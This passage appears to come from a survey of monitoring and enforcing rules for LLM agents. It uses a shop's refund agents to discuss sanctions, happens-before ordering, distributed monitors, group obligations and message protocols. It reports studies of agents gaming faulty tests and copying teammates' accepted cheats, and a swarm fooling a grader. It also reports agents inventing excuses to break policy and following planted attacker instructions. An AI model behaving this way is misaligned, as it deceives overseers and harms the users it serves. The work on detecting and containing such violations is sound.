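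Suspension depends much less on how the model responds to it. A firm that cannot produce is harmless for those rounds, even if the model ignores the penalty. The refund agent has no profits to fine. A note that it "lost 50 points" would be only another instruction, and it would be missing from the next conversation unless the shop's software added it. But the shop could lower the agent's refund limit from $500 to $100 after an unapproved payment, or remove the payment tool for a week. The older theorists would recognise this as a sanction, since it takes away something the agent needs for its task. It also works on a model that ignores penalties, because it blocks some future payments. If the shop rents the agent from a supplier, it could fine the supplier, which has money to lose and can change the agent.

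### Irreversible harm and justified exceptions

The case for blocking is strongest when nobody can undo the act. If the agent sends $620 to a fraudster, neither a report nor a fine brings the money back. Penalties also fail to deter an agent that follows planted instructions, because it has mistaken an attacker's text for its user's request and isn't weighing a gain against a penalty.

The older argument for letting agents break norms is that some situations arise that the rule's author didn't foresee, like the drive to the hospital in Dignum and Dignum's example. Benchmarks of blocking can't test this argument because they treat the written policy as correct, so an agent that broke a rule for a good reason would be marked as failing. Monitors also misjudge situations that the rule's author did foresee. The general rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed on AgentDojo would have interrupted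 almost a third of harmless runs if they had been used to block actions.

However, the argument assumes that the agent can recognise a justified exception. Anand and colleagues found that agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund for a customer whose only argument was a threat to complain. Agents like these shouldn't decide when to make an exception to a rule. ContrAgent can pass a blocked call to a person, who can check the reason and decide whether to allow the exception.

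A refund may still fall due tonight while every supervisor is away. The shop could always block payments to a new account, since it is least likely to recover those. It could let an unapproved refund to the original card through, up to a fixed sum, once the deadline is an hour away. It could then block every other call by the agent until the agent has reported to finance. If such a refund is wrong, the money has gone to a known customer, and the shop can ask for it back. Where the bank allows it, the shop could also delay every large transfer by a few hours, so that a report arrives while somebody can still stop the transfer.

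## What changes when several agents act together?

Delaying a transfer helps only if someone who can stop it learns of the problem in time, and with several agents that information has to pass through more steps. Suppose the shop splits the refund work among three LLM agents. A sales agent writes to customers, a payments agent pays refunds, and a supervisor agent approves refunds above $500. The trace is the same as before: the sales agent makes the promise on day 1, the payments agent pays $620 at 14:00 on day 4, and the supervisor agent has approved nothing. But each agent now keeps its own log, with times from its own clock. No single log contains all the events, and when something goes wrong, it may be unclear which agent is to blame.

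### "Before" without a shared clock

Suppose the supervisor agent did approve the refund, at 13:58 according to its log. A monitor that merges the logs by time puts the approval two minutes before the payment and reports that rule 1 is satisfied. But if the supervisor agent's clock is three minutes slow, the approval came at 14:01, after the payment. Even with perfect clocks, the approval message might not have reached the payments agent until 14:03. The payments agent would then have paid without knowing the decision, and would have paid even if the supervisor agent had refused.

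Computer scientists handle this with the happens-before relation, which Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. Palumbo and colleagues adapt it to LLM agents, and it supplies the arrows in FORGE's event graph. Write a ≺ b for "a happens before b". The relation has three sources:

- Local order: a ≺ b if one agent produces a and later produces b.
- Message order: a ≺ b if an agent receives message a and later produces b.
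- Tool order: a tool call happens before its result, and the result happens before any later event that uses it.

The relation also follows chains, so if a ≺ b and b ≺ c, then a ≺ c. Two events that no chain connects are concurrent, whatever their time stamps. Rule 1 now requires that for every payment p above $500 there is an approval a, for the same refund and sum, with a ≺ p. Time stamps can mislead a monitor in both directions:

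| Approval, by the supervisor agent's clock | Payment, by the payments agent's clock | When the approval reaches the payments agent | Order by time stamps | Order by happens-before | Rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:50 | 14:00 | Before it pays | Approval first | Approval first | Satisfied |
| 13:58 | 14:00 | After it pays | Approval first | Concurrent | Violated |
| 14:02 (the clock is fast) | 14:00 | Before it pays | Payment first | Approval first | Satisfied |

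Rule 1 is meant to make the payer wait for a decision, and in the second case the agent did not wait, because it could not have known of the decision. A shop that cares only whether a supervisor agreed might still want to accept that case. Happens-before is also a weak test of waiting, since the agent may have received the approval and ignored it.

The relation also helps a monitor check second-hand claims. Suppose the sales agent tells the payments agent, "the supervisor has approved this". If the supervisor did approve it, a chain of messages leads from the approval through the sales agent to the payment. If the sales agent made it up, the chain goes back only to the sales agent's message, and a monitor that requires the supervisor agent's approval will find none. Palumbo and colleagues list this case among their threats, describing an attacker who takes over one agent to make another do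 something unauthorised.

Rules 2 and 3 measure time, so they still need clocks. If every clock is within a minute of the true time, the measured gap between the payment and the report can be wrong by up to two minutes. A report logged 24 hours and one minute after the payment may therefore have been on time, but one logged 24 hours and three minutes after the payment was certainly late.

### Monitors that share what they observe

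The shop could copy all three logs to one central monitor. When there are too many events for one monitor, or different companies own the agents, each agent can have a local monitor that exchanges observations with its neighbours. *Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing* (Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, 2014) works out how quickly such a network detects violations.

Their example is a motorway with a priority lane. A car in that lane must leave it or get a permit before the traffic becomes dense. One monitor detects which lane the car is in, another measures the traffic, and a third reads the permit register, so none of them can detect a violation alone. The lane and permit monitors communicate only through the traffic monitor, and each message takes one step to arrive. At step 1 the traffic becomes dense while the car is in the lane without a permit. The traffic monitor receives the other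 two readings at step 2 and reports the violation, even though the car has just obtained its permit. If the lane monitor were responsible for the rule, it would report the violation at step 3, because the permit reading would take two steps to reach it.

A monitor receives an observation after a delay of one step for each link on the shortest path to a monitor that can make it. As in the earlier work on imperfect monitors, a local monitor reports a violation only if every trace consistent with its observations contains one. Testerink and colleagues prove that if the network detects a violation, it does so within as many steps as there are monitors.

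In the shop, the payments agent's monitor is the natural place to check rule 1, because it observes payments immediately and is one link away from the approvals. That link adds a one-step delay, which is too long to block a payment unless the payment is held until the answer arrives.

When monitors have permanent gaps in what they can observe, one can sometimes detect violations that another misses. Suppose the sales agent can promise refunds by email or by chat, and one monitor sees only the emails while another sees only the chats. Each misses broken promises made on the other channel, but if both can also see payments and deadlines, together they find them all.

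The method assumes that all the monitors run in step, which Testerink and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic in a distributed system. This assumption lets a monitor draw conclusions from a missing message. If the supervisor agent's monitor has sent no approval by the expected step, the other monitors can infer that no approval was given. Over an ordinary network, the message might be late instead, so the supervisor agent's monitor would have to send explicit statements such as "no approval for order 1234 among my first 57 events".

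### Who would pay to monitor?

A shop that owns all three agents can run the monitors itself. In a marketplace with hundreds of owners, everyone benefits when others obey the rules, but each owner would prefer that somebody else check. Fines could pay for monitoring, but an agent that faces a fine can leave and return under another name.

*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) proposes paying for monitoring with tokens. In its example, agents post content on a website that forbids abusive or copyrighted material. An agent pays one token per post, and a volunteer who checks a post earns tokens only by finding a violation. If a share b of posts break the rule by accident, the reward is 1/b tokens. With one bad post in 50, the reward is 50 tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the price of one post.

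The agents pay one another, which keeps the total number of tokens constant. The fee goes to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent pays the reward. If a central bank took the fees and paid the rewards instead, a run of bad luck for the checkers would leave too few tokens for anyone to post, and a lucky run would leave everyone with so many that nobody would volunteer to check. An agent volunteers whenever it has fewer tokens than a set threshold. Alechina and colleagues prove that, with enough sufficiently patient agents, none can gain more than a tiny amount by departing from this strategy, and that every post gets checked. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens was stable.

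Deliberate violations make perfect enforcement impossible. If checkers caught every violation, nobody would attempt one. Checkers would then find nothing and earn nothing, so they would stop checking, and violations would pay again. The solution is to check only some of the posts, chosen after the agent has submitted them. Let an honest post be worth 1 to the agent and a forbidden one κ, which is more than 1. If the system checks each post with probability 1 − 1/κ, a forbidden post gets through with probability 1/κ and is worth

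(1/κ) × κ = 1

on average, the same as an honest one. If cheating is worth 1.25, the system has to check 20% of posts, and if it is worth 5, it has to check 80%. By raising the reward for finding a violation, the designer can make violations as rare as desired, though never zero.

The scheme covers only prohibitions, and it requires proof that anyone can verify with almost no effort. Under that requirement, false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations would have earned no reward. An unapproved payment can be proved this way if approvals have signed records. A rude message can't, because checkers could dispute indefinitely whether it was rude.

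### Dividing a duty among agents

With three agents, rule 2 becomes a group obligation. If day 8 passes without a payment, a monitor can detect only that the group has failed.

In *Fair decomposition of group obligations*, Alechina, van der Hoek and Logan study how to turn a group obligation into individual ones. In their example, two flatmates must share a week's chores: groceries and watering the plants on Monday, dusting and vacuuming on Tuesday, watering on Thursday, and dusting on Saturday. Each can do only one chore a day. The first flatmate will dust once, vacuum once, and shop or water as often as needed. The second offers either to buy groceries once, or to dust once and water twice. The groceries offer does not work, because the first flatmate would have to both dust and vacuum on Tuesday. The other offer allows two workable divisions, which differ only in who waters the plants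 on Thursday.

A division of a group's obligation among its members is effective if the obligation is fulfilled whenever everyone does their part. It should also be minimal, so that nobody has unnecessary duties, and fair by the group's own standards, which might require that no member does all the work. Even deciding whether a division exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case, but this isn't an obstacle for three agents.

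Some individual duties should be conditional on earlier steps. Nobody can decorate a house that the builders haven't built, so the decorator's duty begins only once it stands. The shop could divide rule 2 in the same way:

| Agent | Duty | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | Tell the other two agents about a promise on the day it makes it | None |
| Supervisor agent | Decide within two days of the parcel's return | The sales agent has told it about the promise |
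| Payments agent | Pay within two days of the approval | The supervisor agent has approved |

If no payment has arrived by day 8, the monitor looks for the earliest unfulfilled duty. The payments agent isn't at fault if the supervisor agent never answered, and the supervisor agent isn't at fault if it was never told about the promise. In the earlier case of the buyer and the finance department, where the monitor could blame only the pair, this check would have shown which one was at fault.

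However, the division in the table isn't effective, because every agent can do its part without the customer getting the money. The supervisor agent fulfills its duty even if it decides against the refund. The shop could fix this by requiring the sales agent to get approval before it promises anything above $500.

In the actual trace, the payments agent broke rule 1 by itself. If it had relied on a false claim of approval from the sales agent, it would still have broken the rule, but the sales agent would share the blame. The monitor can report the sales agent's part only if the shop has a rule against making such claims.

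Delegation raises the same issue for promises. The sales agent made the commitment, but only the payments agent can keep it. Yolum and Singh's definition of delegation frees the sales agent, so it doesn't have to notice a missing payment, whereas Singh's later definition requires it to follow up. Promise theory holds that an agent can promise only its own behaviour and can't transfer the promise. The sales agent could then promise only to request the refund, although the customer read a promise of the refund itself.

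The choice makes little difference to the customer, whose claim is against the shop. Liu (2026) points out in *The Civilization Framework*, a proposal for communication between different people's agents, that since the 1990s American statutes have attributed the acts of automated agents to whoever deploys them. Inside the shop, Singh's later definition is safer for a monitor to use, because if a hand-over is lost, the duty stays open and has a known owner.

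### Messages with checkable conditions

All of this is easier if the agents' messages show what they depend on. In BSPL (the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language), which Singh introduced in 2011, a designer specifies what information a sender must already have before it may send each message. A protocol for large refunds might contain these messages:

```
Sales -> Supervisor: Ask[out order key, out amount]
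Supervisor -> Payments: Approve[in order key, in amount,
                                out approval, out decision]
Supervisor -> Sales: Refuse[in order key, in amount, out decision]
Payments -> Bank: Pay[in order key, in amount, in approval,
                      out receipt]
```

The sender must already know every value marked "in" from earlier messages. It sets the values marked "out" itself, but only if it doesn't already know them. Messages with the same key, here the order number, belong to the same case, and each value can be set only once per case.

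These few lines replace several rules. Only an Approve message creates an approval, so the payments agent can't send a valid Pay message until it has received an approval. This is the happens-before version of rule 1. The agent can't pay $620 on an approval for $520, because both messages must contain the same amount. It can't pay twice, because the first payment has already set the receipt. The supervisor agent can't both approve and refuse, because each message sets the decision.

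*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) presents software that applies such protocols to working agents. An adapter sits between the agent's decision-making code and the network, and offers the agent only the messages it may currently send, with known values filled in. If a buyer's code tries to accept and reject the same offer, the adapter sends neither message. Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way always comply with the protocol. The protocol still works if messages arrive out of order or get lost, because it depends on what each agent knows and the adapter can safely resend messages.

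A later language, Langshaw, also lets a designer state who has the "sayso" over each piece of information. In the purchase example from *Langshaw* (Singh, Christie and Chopra, 2024), buyer and seller can both propose a price, but if they do so at the same moment, the seller's price is used. The shop would give the supervisor agent sole sayso over approvals, so that nothing the sales agent wrote could create one. A designer can also declare that two actions exclude each other, or that one blocks the other. A program then checks the protocol before anyone uses it. For example, it detects that the buyer could reject goods while the shipper is delivering them if the designer forgets to make "accept" and "reject" exclusive.

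These protocols restrict what agents may send but never require them to send anything, so a supervisor agent that ignores every request complies. The shop would still need commitments with deadlines to detect missing replies. It would also have to ensure that the payments agent can reach the bank only through the adapter.

### What current LLM-agent protocols leave out

Companies have mostly standardised how agents connect to tools, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and how they hand tasks to one another, through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). An A2A task passes through states such as submitted, working, completed, failed and cancelled. A monitor can use these states to tell that the payments agent has "completed" its task, but not whether anyone had promised the money or approved the payment. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues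 (2026) classify nine protocols in current use and identify policy enforcement as a research gap.

*Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) argues that A2A and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) are also too informal, because they rely on data formats, prose and examples. A2A, for instance, doesn't make clear whether an agent may resume a cancelled task. UCP assumes, but doesn't state, that a customer's agent waits for each answer before sending its next message. If the agent changes an order and confirms it without waiting, the confirmation may arrive before the change, and the shop will then send the wrong goods.

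Christie and colleagues rewrote UCP's checkout procedure in Langshaw and connected their agent to Google's sample shop server through a translating program. The agent completed its purchases, so a company could adopt such protocols without waiting for its trading partners to do the same. The agent had 97 lines of code and the translator had 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. They call the test a demonstration of feasibility. They also suggest a language model could in principle choose from the messages the adapter offers, but the customer's agent in the test was a conventional program.

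There is little evidence that commitment tracking works between language models. Marsden and colleagues' simulated settlement comes close, but its inhabitants had standing duties and didn't make promises to one another. Liu proposes that each party keep a ledger of commitments and that both sign any important change, but Liu's experiment tests whether a model believes what another agent tells it, not whether the ledgers work. When the model had little means of checking, it adopted 54.2% of false claims that arrived before it had formed its own answer and 31.6% of those that arrived afterwards. When it could check fully, the first figure fell to 4.2%. Liu treats these results as exploratory because a planned check on the experiment failed, and they cover only one model. They still suggest giving the payments agent a way to look up approvals, so that it doesn't have to rely on the sales agent's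 word.

### How violations spread

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents pick up violations from one another, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. In most experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it.

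Working alone, 7% of agents built on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

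The 44% cheating rate is probably due to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents that read this sentence and had no teammate's work to copy, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and did not read the sentence.

The effect doesn't always occur. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026) found a similar result in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* after planting an approved test hack in a code repository and running Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the hack, but none removed it either, so it would still have been there for the next agent.

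For monitoring, the most worrying result is that catching a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. These figures for gpt-5.6-luna come from separate experiments:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |
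| An accepted cheat, with a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |

Of the 172 agents that read the reviewed work, 59 went on to cheat, even though the reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats. That result would be excellent for a monitor that judges each agent separately. Warnings worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after.

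Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also seems to depend on the task.

Vaid offers two explanations. The accepted label may act as permission, or the record may simply show agents a method that works when every honest solution fails. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. The difference matters to the shop because a payments agent already knows how to pay without approval, so if agents copy mainly for the method, unapproved refunds should spread less than test hacks. The study can't settle this because all its tasks were programming problems.

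Violations have also spread in less controlled settings. The news site tbreak describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which a swarm of agents had solved 37 mathematical problems honestly. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader, the trick spread through a shared library, and the swarm used it to pass the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by exposing false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no means of stopping the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents shared exploits on a message board, with no evidence so far that any of them tried to report it. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the board changed their behaviour.

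A shop therefore can't estimate how its team will behave by testing each agent alone. Spot checks also become less reliable, because violations that spread come in clusters, and a sample taken before the first cluster is little help in predicting the following week. A wrong "satisfied" verdict also does more harm. If the shared case file marks the unapproved $620 refund as completed without problems, every payments agent that reads the file sees that the system accepted it.

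The monitor should withhold that mark until it has checked for the approval, much as Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. If it later finds a violation, it can use the happens-before relation to list every agent that had read the entry and examine their later payments first. Removing the entry from the shared file might protect agents that haven't read it yet, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research.
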